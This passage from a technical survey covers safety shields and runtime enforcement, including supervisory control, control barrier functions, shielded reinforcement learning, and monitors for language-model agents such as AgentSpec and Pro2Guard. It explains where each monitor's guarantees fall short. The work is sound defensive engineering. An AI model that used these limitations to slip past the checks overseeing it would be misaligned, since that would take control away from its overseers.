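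The enforcer must satisfy five conditions. Its output must obey the property (soundness). It cannot retract events it has already released (monotonicity). It must release exactly one event for each event it receives (instantaneity), which rules out halting, delaying and inserting steps. If the latest event is acceptable after everything released so far, the enforcer must leave it unchanged (transparency). It must also process the input before it receives the output (causality).

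Under these conditions, not every safety property is enforceable. Pinisetty and colleagues give the example of an automaton that accepts every first event and rejects every second one. A security automaton would halt the program after one step, but a synchronous enforcer must release an event at the second tick, and any event it releases violates the property. They prove that a property is enforceable exactly when every non-error state of its automaton has at least one event that avoids the error state. If some states fail this test, their algorithm merges them with the error state and tests again, until no more states fail or the initial state does.

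This is almost the same as computing the winning region, except that a state is good for a shield only if the system has a safe answer to every behaviour of the environment, whereas Pinisetty and colleagues require only one safe pair of input and output, because their enforcer can change the input too. For example, if the property is "the signals A and B never occur together, and neither do B and R", and the environment sends A and B together, the enforcer drops at least one of them before it reaches the program.

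Editing an input is reasonable if the input is a message that the program will act on, but less useful if it is a measurement. If an enforcer changes the distance to a cliff from 2 cells to 20 before the reading reaches a car's controller, the edited trace will satisfy the property, but the car will still go over the cliff. The guarantee covers only the events the enforcer releases, so a designer has to ask whether those are the events that matter.

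The enforcers took little time to run. Pinisetty and colleagues tested them on a 1 GHz embedded processor with models ranging from a few dozen lines of code to a pacemaker connected to a deliberately faulty model of a heart. The enforcer increased the mean time per tick by 12 to 39 percent, depending on the model. The percentage increase was smallest for the largest model, the pacemaker with the faulty heart, where the time rose from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds. However, no model had more than three properties.

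### Supervisory control

Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. Control engineers had made the same distinction in the 1980s. In the supervisory control theory of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, a *plant* is an automaton whose transitions carry events, and the designer divides the events into controllable and uncontrollable ones. A *supervisor* observes the events and may disable only the controllable ones.

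Most of this applies directly to a pre-shield. The controllable events are the agent's actions, the uncontrollable ones are the environment's moves, and the plant is the environment model. Suppose a tailwind can push the moving car one extra cell at each step. The supervisor cannot disable the wind, so it has to allow for the extra cells. Braking from speed 4 may now take 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 cells, and the smallest safe distance rises from 7 to 10. A shield computed from the same model would have the same smallest safe distance.

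The theory also has a precise counterpart to minimal interference. Write L(P‖S) for the set of event sequences that the plant P can produce under the supervisor S. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines S as *maximally permissive* if L(P‖S′) ⊆ L(P‖S) for every other valid supervisor S′. Such a supervisor permits everything that any valid supervisor permits, just as the most permissive shield does for safety properties.

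A supervisor must also be *nonblocking*. The designer marks some states as completed tasks, such as "parked", and from every state the supervised plant can reach, some sequence of events must lead to a marked state. Nonblocking differs from both safety and liveness. A supervisor that lets the car drive back and forth forever is nonblocking if the car could park at any time, even though never parking violates the liveness property "the car eventually parks". A shield for a safety property need not be nonblocking, so it may keep the car safe in a place from which it can never park.

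Another difference is that supervisors in the basic theory only disable events. A plant in which every controllable event is disabled can wait for an uncontrollable one, but the car cannot wait. At distance 7 and speed 4, something must make the car brake before it moves on, as well as forbid accelerating and holding. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory with forcible events, which a supervisor can impose. A state that relies on forcing becomes bad once every forcible event from it leads to a bad state. A shield's backward search discards a state with no allowed action left in the same way.

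With ordinary supervisors, if one restriction is controllable within a second, and the second within a third, the first is controllable within the third. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* gives an example in which this fails when supervisors can also force events. With forcing, a designer who restricts a plant in two stages, each valid, may therefore end up with a restriction that is not valid for the original plant.

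Reactive synthesis developed largely apart from supervisory control. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) is an introduction for both communities that makes the connection mathematically precise, and Schmuck (2019) worked out a relation between the two fields for processes that never terminate. Algorithms from one field can then be used in the other, but reactive synthesis typically produces one strategy with one action per situation. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) gives a small robot example in which translating the problem into reactive synthesis yields a supervisor that enables at most one controllable event in each state. Such a supervisor is usually not the most permissive one.

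Shielding thus combines the permissiveness of supervisory control with the specifications of reactive synthesis. Its theoretical additions are fairly modest. Designers can write the rules in temporal logic, although supervisory control already accepted requirements as automata or as conditions on states. Post-shields replace outputs instead of disabling events, and the shield that Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015 needs no plant model because it allows for every possible input. The larger change was to let a learning agent choose among the allowed events to maximize reward, a choice that a supervisor leaves open.

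### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), works without solving a game. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system. A decision module switches to a simple, verified backup controller before the system leaves the set of states from which the backup can recover.

For the car, the backup could be "always brake". It recovers from every state with a distance of at least 1 + v(v − 1)/2. These states also make up the winning region, because no other action would do better than braking. In general, though, the backup recovers from fewer states than the best possible strategy. Suppose the car can turn into a side road at distance 2 when its speed is 4. From distance 6 and speed 4, it can hold its speed and turn off at the next step. A shield whose model included the side road would permit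 this, but a Simplex system whose backup only brakes would have to intervene earlier.

With Simplex, engineers need to analyse only one simple controller instead of every strategy. That may be possible for systems whose games are far too large to solve, including ones with continuous states. Könighofer and colleagues mention Simplex among the methods that guarantee safety in continuous settings. Its decision module tends to leave the backup controller in control until the system has recovered, while a shield replaces a single output and returns control at the next step. Simplex therefore tends to interrupt a learning agent for longer.

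### Safeguards for continuous dynamics

Real cars do not move in cells. *Control barrier functions* work directly with equations of motion. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed them for this purpose in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2017). The designer finds a function h of the state that is nonnegative on a safe set, and the safeguard permits only control inputs u for which

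ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the system never crosses it. Whenever the controller requests some other input, the safeguard substitutes the closest one that satisfies the condition.

Let d be the distance to the cliff, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking. A car braking at full strength needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b). With acceleration u, the distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, which gives ḣ = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

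u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With v = 4 cells per second and b = 1 cell per second squared, the stopping distance is 8 cells instead of 6, because the continuous car slows down gradually. If α = 1 per second, the car may accelerate by up to 2 cells per second squared at distance 20. At distance 12 it may not accelerate, at distance 10 it must brake at half strength, and at distance 8 it must brake fully. The intervention grows gradually, whereas the shield for the car on cells switches from allowing an action to forbidding it.

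With a barrier function, the designer has to build the look-ahead into h. If h were just the distance d, then ḣ would be −v, which the current acceleration does not affect. The condition would limit the car's speed but give no way of choosing an acceleration that keeps it within that limit. The better function includes the stopping distance, which provides the look-ahead that a shield gets from its backward search. Finding a good h is easy for one car and a cliff, but there is no generally reliable way to do it for complicated dynamics with limited braking or steering. In this basic form, the method also only keeps the system inside a set, and rules about the order of events need additional machinery.

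*Predictive safety filters* compute their look-ahead while the system runs. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a filter that searches at each step for a plan that starts as close as possible to the requested input, obeys all constraints and ends in a set known to be safe. If the filter finds such a plan, it carries out the first step. If it finds no new plan at a later step, it can continue with the rest of the old one.

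On the grid of cells, the safe set could be "standing still". At distance 9 and speed 4, the filter looks for a plan that begins with holding the speed. It finds none, because the car would then be at distance 5 with speed 4 and could no longer stop in time, so the filter brakes, as the shield does. The plan must have enough steps for the car to stop. A car at speed 4 needs four steps to reach speed 0, so a filter that plans only two steps ahead would not let the car reach speed 4 even on an empty plain. A shield does this computation in advance and only looks up the answer at run time. The filter needs no table of states, but it has to solve an optimization problem before every deadline, and its guarantee requires a good enough model of the dynamics and of any disturbances.

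### Penalties and cost limits in learning

All the safeguards so far change what the system does when it acts. Another option is to try to teach a learning agent to avoid dangerous actions. Könighofer and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into three approaches: changing the reward to discourage unsafe actions, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and shielding.

A penalty reduces the reward for an unsafe action but doesn't forbid it. Suppose a risky manoeuvre near the cliff earns the car 1 extra point and has a 1 percent chance of sending it over, for which the penalty is 50. The expected loss is 0.5, so an agent that maximizes expected reward should take the risk. With a penalty of 1,000, it should avoid the manoeuvre, but the designer rarely knows the probabilities needed to set the penalty. If the penalty is very large, the agent can also learn not to move.

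Cost constraints avoid this guesswork by letting the designer state how much harm is acceptable. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name, the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. If going over the cliff has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.001 per trip, the car may go over once in a thousand trips on average. Because the limit applies to the average, the car could still go over on any particular trip. The solution to the learning problem meets the limit, but an agent may exceed it many times while it is still learning.

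In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone received a negative reward for colliding with buildings or with a second drone. Without a shield, the drone learned to avoid collisions only after many of them, whereas the shielded drone never collided. Both eventually earned about the same reward. The test took place in a small grid world where the shield's model was correct, so it shows shielding under favourable conditions.

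Penalties and cost limits have the advantage of needing no environment model. They may be the only option discussed here when nobody can describe a danger with a finite set of states but harm can be recognized after it happens. A designer can also combine them with a shield by penalizing risky actions that the shield still permits.

### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, have increased interest in run-time enforcement. Several of the resulting enforcement systems are called "shields" or are described as offering similar guarantees. They are shields in the sense used in synthesis only if they have a specification, an environment model, and an algorithm that uses both to look ahead.

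*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a small language for writing rules. Each rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response, which may be to stop the agent, ask the user, take a different action or have the language model examine its own plan. For example, a rule might require the user's approval before the agent deletes files. Wang and colleagues report that such rules prevented unsafe executions in over 90 percent of cases with agents that write code, with milliseconds of overhead. AgentSpec uses a specification but no environment model and no game. Apart from its richer set of responses, it is a monitor of the kind Schneider described.

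*ShieldAgent* (2025), by Chen, Kang and Li, extracts rules from written policy documents, groups them by the actions they concern, and gives them weights for probabilistic reasoning. One language-model agent then uses tools and generated code to check another's actions against the relevant rules. Chen and colleagues report that it found 90.1 percent of violations on their benchmark. The rules serve as a rough specification, although a language model extracted them and may have misread the documents. Despite its name, the system is not a shield in the sense used here, because it judges current actions without computing which later states could become unavoidable.

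*Pro2Guard* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, comes closest to synthesis. It groups an agent's situations into a finite set of abstract states and marks some of them as unsafe. It then uses records of earlier runs to learn a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. While the agent runs, Pro2Guard computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current one and intervenes if that probability exceeds the user's threshold.

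Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household robots and self-driving cars. With low thresholds, it intervened early in up to 93.6 percent of the unsafe household tasks. The agent still completed up to 80.4 percent of tasks when it was asked to reconsider instead of being stopped. In the driving scenarios, it predicted every collision and traffic violation, in one case 38.66 seconds ahead. The test situations were similar to the ones it learned from, and the two household figures are the best results from different settings.

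Pro2Guard is better described as a predictive monitor than as a synthesized shield. It has a specification, a model and look-ahead, but its model is a Markov chain, which contains no choices. The chain describes what the agent and its surroundings usually do together, so the computed risk is the risk *if the agent carries on as before*. A shield's decision instead depends on whether the agent could still stay safe. If the chain came from careful drivers who always brake in time, Pro2Guard would assign little risk to a car at distance 7 and speed 4, even if a new driver were about to accelerate. If it came from reckless drivers, Pro2Guard would intervene at distance 20, where the car can still be kept safe. Because the chain does not separate the effects of different actions, it also cannot be used to list the safe ones.

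This need not be a defect in every application. Unlike the car, a language-model agent can delay many of its actions while its surroundings stay mostly the same. If a monitor stops the agent from sending a message, nothing else happens. Schneider's two-state automaton would be enough to enforce the rule "send nothing after reading a private file", provided the designer has identified every way the agent can read a file or send a message. Look-ahead is necessary when the agent controls something that keeps moving, has a deadline to meet, or can take a harmless-looking step after which every option breaks a rule.

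The safeguards compare as follows.

| Safeguard | What it needs | When it acts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security automaton | A safety property and the power to halt the program | Just before a violation | No violation, if halting is itself safe |
| Edit automaton or buffering | A property and actions that can wait | Until it knows that the withheld actions are legal | Renewal properties, including all safety properties |
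| Synchronous enforcer | A safety automaton and permission to edit inputs and outputs | At the step that would reach a bad state | The edited trace satisfies the property |
| Supervisor | A plant model and a division into controllable and uncontrollable events | Before each event, by disabling some | Safety and a way to complete the task, with the least restriction |
| Shield with an environment model | A safety specification and a conservative model | At the last step from which safety is certain | No violation while the model holds |
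| Simplex | A verified backup controller and a switching rule | Before the backup can no longer recover | Safety, if the analysis of the backup is correct |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a suitable function h | Continuously, more strongly near the boundary | The system stays in the safe set, if the equations hold |
| Predictive safety filter | A model of the dynamics, a safe final set and fast optimization | When no safe plan begins with the requested input | Constraints hold, if a first plan exists and the model is good enough |
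| Penalty or cost limit | A signal that measures harm | During learning | At most a limit on average harm, and nothing for a single step |
| AgentSpec | Hand-written or generated rules | When an event triggers a rule | The response to each rule that is triggered, without look-ahead |
| ShieldAgent | Policy documents and a second language model | When it checks an action | No formal guarantee for the whole run |
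| Pro2Guard | Records of earlier runs and a set of unsafe states | When the predicted risk exceeds a threshold | A statistical estimate of risk, if the agent behaves as it did before |

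## Correcting the outputs of a finished system

A finished circuit produces one output per step and cannot choose from a list of safe actions, so it needs a post-shield. Without an environment model, the shield must handle any input and any output from the circuit at every step.

The traffic-light controller of Bloem and colleagues shows why this is difficult. Write gr for "highway green, farm road red", and rg, rr and gg likewise. In this notation, the three rules for the crossing are:

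1. The output is never gg.
2. When an emergency vehicle approaches, the output is rr.
3. The output never changes from gr to rg, or from rg to gr, without an rr in between.

### Why the third rule needs memory

The first two rules concern one step at a time, so a truth table covers every case. Let p be 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches, and let h and f be 1 when the design gives green to the highway and to the farm road. Four of the eight rows are legal. In three more, p is 1 and at least one road has green, so the shield must output rr. In the remaining row, p is 0 and the design outputs gg, which the shield may change to gr, rg or rr. If the designer picks gr, the corrected lights are

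h′ = ¬p ∧ h
f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

For these two rules, the synthesis tool produced a circuit with three gates and no memory.

Under the third rule, whether an output is legal depends on the previous output. The specification automaton therefore has three states besides the error state: H after the highway has had green, F after the farm road has had green, and B after both have had red. From B, every output that obeys the first two rules is legal. From H, rg is an error, and from F, gr is an error.

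### What a correction leaves open

Once the shield has replaced an output, the lights at the crossing no longer match what the design produced, so the design's next output may be illegal. In their 2017 article, Bloem and colleagues give the example of a crossing without an emergency signal. The design outputs rr, gg, gr, gr, rr, and the shield has to replace the gg at step 2. If it shows rg, the design's gr at step 3 becomes illegal, and the shield has to replace it with rr. If it shows rr at step 2, the gr at step 3 can pass. The same error therefore leads to two corrections in the first case and one in the second, and the shield has to choose between them before step 3 happens.

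The design's later outputs are also hard to judge. Suppose the automaton is in F and the design outputs gg, followed by gr. The gr is a second error if a fault turned rg into gg, but it is legal if the fault turned rr into gg. The signals do not show which of these happened.

Bloem and colleagues treat a wrong output as if it had been some legal one, and keep every state that a legal output could have led to. They count a later output as a new error only if it is illegal from all of those states.

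### Building the shield

The first component is a *violation monitor*, which reads the design's inputs and uncorrected outputs. The algorithm first solves the safety game on the specification automaton to build it, as for the water tank. An error begins when the design leaves the winning region, even if it has not yet broken a rule.

Each state of the monitor is a set of automaton states. If the design's output is legal from at least one state in the set, the monitor follows the output from the states where it is legal and drops the others. If the output is illegal from all of them, the monitor reports an error and moves to the set of all states that a legal output could have reached under the same input. This is called a subset construction. The following table shows the result for the traffic light. Its first four output columns assume that no emergency vehicle is near.

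| Possible states | gg | gr | rg | rr | Emergency, output not rr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | error, then H or B | H | error, then H or B | B | error, then B |
| F | error, then F or B | error, then F or B | F | B | error, then B |
| B | error, then H, B or F | H | F | B | error, then B |
| H or B | error, then H, B or F | H | F | B | error, then B |
| F or B | error, then H, B or F | H | F | B | error, then B |
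| H, B or F | error, then H, B or F | H | F | B | error, then B |

The monitor also contains a recovery counter. An error sets the counter to a number k, and each later step without an error lowers it by one until it reaches 0. The shield may change an output only in a step that leaves the counter above 0, which means only the step where the error occurs if k = 1, and also the next step if k = 2.

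The second component, the *deviation monitor*, has two states, which record whether the shield's latest output matched the design's.

The algorithm then combines both monitors with the specification automaton, which reads the *corrected* outputs. The violation monitor and the automaton can therefore be in different states, which represents a crossing whose state no longer matches the design's. In each round, the environment picks the input and the design's output, and the shield picks the corrected output. A winning shield therefore works with any design. The shield loses if the corrected trace breaks a rule or if the shield changes an output when the counter is at 0.

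The algorithm solves this safety game for k = 1. If the shield cannot win, it raises k by one and tries again.

The table shows why k = 1 is enough for the traffic light. After any error, B is one of the possible states, so the design's next output may be anything that is legal from B. The shield can pass on all those outputs only if the crossing really is in B, so it replaces every erroneous output with rr.

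### k-stabilization and the fail-safe mode

Bloem and colleagues call a shield's interference minimal if the distance between its outputs and the design's never exceeds a second distance, which measures how badly the design has violated the rules. As long as the design can still satisfy the rules, the second distance is 0, so the shield must leave the design's outputs unchanged.

A *k-stabilizing* shield is one way to make "as little as possible" precise. When the design's error makes a violation unavoidable in the worst case, the shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the error. The limit is on the number of steps, so changing gg to rr (two lights) and changing gg to gr (one light) each count as one step of deviation.

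The definition assumes that errors are rare. If a second error comes while the counter is above 1, the shield permanently enters a *fail-safe mode*. There it still enforces the rules, but its outputs no longer have to resemble the design's, so it could show red to both roads forever. A 1-stabilizing shield never enters this mode, because its counter never exceeds 1.

### The shield at work

Bloem and colleagues tested the traffic shield on a textbook controller in which they had planted two bugs. If the last car left the farm road at one particular moment, the controller switched from rg straight to gr. When an emergency vehicle approached, it turned only the highway light red. Testers could easily miss this second bug, because the farm road has red most of the time anyway. The published trace includes these steps:

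| Step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Design's output | rg | rg | gr | gr | gr | rr | rr | rg | rr |
| Shield's output | rg | rg | rr | gr | gr | rr | rr | rr | rr |
| Possible states before the step | B | F | F | F or B | H | H | B | B | B |

At step 7, the design gives the highway green directly after the farm road, and the shield shows rr instead. A 2-stabilizing shield could have kept rg, but it would then have had to correct step 8 too. After the correction, the monitor tracks both F and B. The gr at step 8 is legal only from B, so the uncertainty lasts for one step. At step 12, an emergency vehicle approaches while the design gives the farm road green. Only rr is legal, and the next state is then certain.

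The tool built this shield in a fraction of a second. After optimization, the circuit had 41 gates and 5 latches (one-bit memories), although two latches are enough to store the behaviour's three distinct states.

Recovery can take longer than the number of changed outputs suggests. In another test, the shield guarded an arbiter for ARM's AMBA bus, where no new access may start until a locked burst of four transfers has finished. Bloem and colleagues gave the arbiter a bug that made it count a transfer before the bus was ready. It therefore sent the start signal for the next burst one step early, and the 1-stabilizing shield blocked it. The arbiter continued as though the burst had begun and did not send another start signal until its count had run out. The shield had changed one signal for one step, which is all that k-stabilization counts, but the bus lost a whole burst as a result.

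### What the synthesis costs

Let R be the number of states in the product of the automata for the rules that the shield must enforce. Engineers may already have proved that the design obeys some other rules, and the shield can rely on these. Let V be the number of states in the product of their automata. Synthesis then takes time

O(k² · 2^(2R) · V⁴ · R²).

The factor 2^(2R) is exponential because the subset construction can produce 2^R sets, and the number of transitions in the game can be as large as the square of the number of states. R can itself be large, because it is the product of the rules' state counts. Three rules with four states each may give R = 64, which makes the factor 2^128. Real rules usually produce far fewer than 2^R sets.

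Bloem and colleagues ran a stress test on a laptop processor with increasingly large combinations of the guarantees in the AMBA specification. They knew of no rules that the design already satisfied.

| Guarantees enforced | Automaton states | Output signals | Smallest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
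| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 6 | unknown | over 1 hour |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | unknown | over 1 hour |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | unknown | over 1 hour |

The number of automaton states does not explain these times by itself. Two combinations have 12 states, but one took a tenth of a second and the other ran for more than an hour. Bloem and colleagues attributed the time-outs to large numbers of states and signals. They did not expect this to matter in practice, since critical rules are usually few and simple. Their later work suggests another explanation, that the tool may have been searching for a k that does not exist.

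### When no finite k exists

A realizable specification can have no k-stabilizing shield for any k. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two output signals, o₁ and o₂. The design must either keep o₁ on and o₂ off forever, or keep o₁ off forever. Any design can satisfy the specification by choosing one option at the first step and staying with it.

Suppose the design starts with both signals on, which is illegal. The shield has to replace this output, and the replacement commits the shield to one of the two options. If it turns o₂ off, the design may keep o₁ off from then on. If it turns o₁ off, the design may continue with o₁ on and o₂ off. Either way, the design makes only one error, but the shield has to change the design's output at every later step.

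If no k works, a search that raises k one step at a time will never end. Bloem and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the safety game with a *Büchi game*, which the shield wins by returning to a given set of states infinitely often. Here, those are the states in which no recovery is in progress. The strategy the algorithm finds depends only on the current state of the game, so its recoveries have a maximum length. Recoveries that grow without limit, taking 2 steps, then 4, then 8 and so on, would need unlimited memory. The algorithm thus either finds a k or proves that none exists.

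With this method, Bloem and colleagues reported in 2017 that none of the three AMBA combinations that had timed out has a k-stabilizing shield.

### Admissible shields

The same 2017 article presents *admissible shields* for such cases. When the shield can guarantee recovery within a finite number of steps whatever the design does, it recovers in the fewest steps possible. Otherwise, it picks the correction that would allow the fastest recovery if the design's next outputs happened to be favorable. The name comes from game theory, where a strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

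In the example with o₁ and o₂, an admissible shield might turn o₂ off. If the design then keeps o₁ on and o₂ off, the deviation ends after one step. If the design keeps o₁ off, the deviation lasts forever, but no other shield could have ruled that out.

To compute an admissible shield, the algorithm first solves the Büchi game and fixes the winning moves wherever the shield can force recovery. In the remaining states, it finds the quickest recovery possible if the shield could also choose the inputs and the design's outputs. For the three difficult AMBA combinations, this took 45, 98 and 432 seconds, and the resulting shields could recover within one or two steps if the design's outputs were favourable. One or two steps is a best case, because the outputs of a design built without a shield in mind are not chosen to help or hinder recovery. The method does not consider how likely the favourable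 sequence of inputs and outputs is.

### Shields for bursts of errors

Errors can come in bursts, one directly after another. *Safety Guards* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2017) mentions radiation and memory failures as possible causes. Bursts violate the assumption behind the fail-safe mode, since two errors in a row may be enough to make a shield with k above 1 permanently stop following the design.

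*Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (Wu, Zeng and Wang, 2016) demonstrates this with a design that has two output signals. The design outputs the illegal value 11 at steps 3 and 4, then the legal values 10, 10, 00 and 00. The 2-stabilizing shield corrects the first error to 01, enters the fail-safe mode at the second and then outputs 01 at every step. It overrides all four of these legal outputs in the printed trace and would continue to override legal outputs after that. The paper's own shield also outputs 01 at steps 3 and 4, but it passes the design's outputs through unchanged from step 5.

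Wu and colleagues' construction removes the counter and the fail-safe state. The violation monitor allows for an error at any step and computes a new set of possible states after each one, however many errors came before. They measure deviation by the Hamming distance, the number of output signals that the shield changes. The shield should now deviate as little as possible at each step separately, copying a correct output exactly and changing as few signals as it can in a wrong one.

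Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of shield on 27 specifications. The k-stabilizing shields could handle bursts in 13, and the new shields in all 27. The new shields were often larger, with 1,405 states instead of 370 for AMBA guarantees 1, 2, 3 and 5. The difference in hardware size is smaller than the state counts suggest, because each extra latch doubles the number of states a circuit can store. Synthesis was sometimes faster and sometimes slower. The new game is larger, but the tool first solves two smaller games, one for correctness and one for deviation, and starts the full computation from their winning regions.

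For AMBA guarantees 1, 2, 4 and 5, Wu and colleagues list a k-stabilizing shield with 101 states, but according to the 2017 article, no such shield exists. Neither paper explains the difference. The shield took 3,993 seconds to compute, slightly longer than the hour after which the 2015 test had stopped.

*Safety Guards* applies the method to the brakes and throttle of a car. One rule requires that if the driver presses the brake pedal with or after the accelerator, the car must brake and close the throttle. In the published trace, the faulty controller leaves the throttle open for two steps in a row. The shield closes it both times and stops interfering at the next step. Wu and colleagues argue that such shields might have prevented several large vehicle recalls, and list the rule each faulty car broke. But they wrote these rules after the failures, and a shield would have helped only if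 someone had thought of the right rule beforehand.

K-stabilization also does not require the fail-safe mode, which Bloem and colleagues made optional in 2017. Without it, their shields keep following the design through any number of errors, but they can need a larger k or a larger circuit. Removing the mode raised the smallest k from 1 to 5 for AMBA guarantees 1, 2 and 3, and increased the circuit from 2,901 gates to 49,840 for one "until" rule with a deadline.

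### Minimizing the total deviation

A correction that changes few signals now may force more changes later. In *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, Pandya and Wakankar (2020) therefore minimize the expected number of changed signals over the current step and the next H steps. Their algorithm gives the shield one point for every output signal it leaves unchanged, averages the score over all input sequences of length H, and keeps the corrections with the highest average. With H = 0, the shield does not look ahead and is the same as the burst-error shield of Wu and colleagues.

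At the traffic light, this can lead to a different correction than k-stabilization does. Suppose both roads have red, no emergency vehicle is near and the design outputs gg. Changing it to gr alters one signal. If the design's four possible outputs are equally likely at the next step, gg and rg will each require one more change, so the expected total is 1 + ½ = 1.5. Changing gg to rr alters two signals, and only another gg will require one more change, so the expected total is 2 + ¼ = 2.25. A shield that minimizes changed signals chooses gr, whereas the 1-stabilizing shield has to choose rr.

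A designer can also set a hard limit on deviation, such as k-stabilization, and minimize total deviation within that limit. Pandya and Wakankar propose another such limit. Their *e,d-shield* may deviate in at most d steps during any period in which the design makes at most e errors.

They compared these options on one requirement: after each signal r, p must stay on until q occurs, and q must occur within five steps. They then computed how often, in the long run, each shield would leave the output unchanged.

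| Limit on deviation | No minimization | Minimization, H = 0 | Minimization, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 83% | 86% |
| k-stabilizing, k = 1 | 71% | 83% | 86% |
| k-stabilizing, k = 3 | 60% | 83% | 86% |
| e,d-shield, e = d = 1 | 75% | 83% | 86% |

The 25 percent in the first row is no better than chance, because a fixed pair of signals matches a random pair a quarter of the time. Once the algorithm minimized deviation, the firm limits made no difference. All the shields with the same H were identical, and none deviated while the design met the requirement. Pandya and Wakankar note that no theorem guarantees this. A firm limit may still be useful for another requirement, since a shield that deviates little on average can still deviate many times in a row.

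Their tool also produced much smaller shields. For the largest combination of AMBA guarantees (5, 6, 9 and 10), its shield had 316 states, compared with 9,174 for the burst-error shield of Wu and colleagues. Much of the earlier shield's size therefore came from the implementation rather than the task.

The percentages depend on the assumption that every input to the shield is equally likely, which Pandya and Wakankar call simplistic. The shield's inputs include the design's outputs, so the calculation treats the design as a source of random bits. But a design that mostly works makes few errors, and what it does after an error depends on its internal state. A realistic average would require statistics on that design's behavior, collected again whenever the design changed.

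## Shielding an agent while it learns

Unlike a finished circuit, a learning agent changes in response to a shield's corrections, because it adjusts its behaviour to whatever follows its actions. The shield therefore has to keep the agent safe without distorting what it learns.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward r and the next state s′. It tries to maximize its *return*, the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step into the future. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another in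 case it turns out better. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a table. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-values, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs a probability for each action.

### Before or after the agent's choice

At the start of each step, a pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions. The agent picks one and the environment carries it out. The shield also reads the agent's choice so that it can update its own state.

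The usual way to build this into a learning algorithm is *action masking*. In PPO, the mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. Suppose the car from the cliff example is at distance 12 with speed 4, where the shield allows holding speed and braking but not accelerating. If the network gives accelerate, hold and brake probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. In DQN, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value, and the update also takes its maximum only over actions the shield allows in the next state.

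A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces only unsafe choices. This works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that such an agent needs no information about the shield.

According to Könighofer and colleagues, pre-shields are simple to integrate when the learning algorithm has a masked version, as PPO and DQN do, but may be difficult to integrate otherwise. Post-shields are generally easy to add, but adding them naively can harm learning. Replacing the agent's actions can slow exploration, and it breaks the connection between the action the agent chose and the reward it received.

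A post-shield's effect on exploration depends on how it replaces unsafe actions. If it always brakes, the agent gets a lot of experience with braking and little with other safe actions. Picking a random safe action spreads the experience more evenly. A third option, common for continuous actions such as steering angles, is to *project* the agent's choice onto the nearest safe action, which produces many actions at the edge of what is safe.

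### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the car is at distance 9 with speed 4 and can only hold its speed or brake. The agent chooses to hold, and the post-shield makes the car brake instead. The car travels 3 cells, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each, 3 in total. To keep the arithmetic short, the episode ends there, all Q-values start at 10, and each update replaces the old value completely.

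The agent should record a reward of 3 for braking, since braking produced that reward. What to record for holding speed is less obvious. The agent can assign it a penalty, say −10, assign it the same reward of 3, or leave its value unchanged because the car never held its speed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the first two options.

The choice also affects earlier states. If the car reached distance 9 by holding its speed at distance 13, it earned 4 for that step. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning moves the value of that step towards 4 + 0.9 × (the highest value at distance 9).

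| Rule | Value of "hold" at distance 9 | Value of "brake" at distance 9 | Target for the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize the rejected action | −10 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Give it the replacement's reward | 3 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Credit only the executed action | 10 (unchanged) | 3 | 13 |

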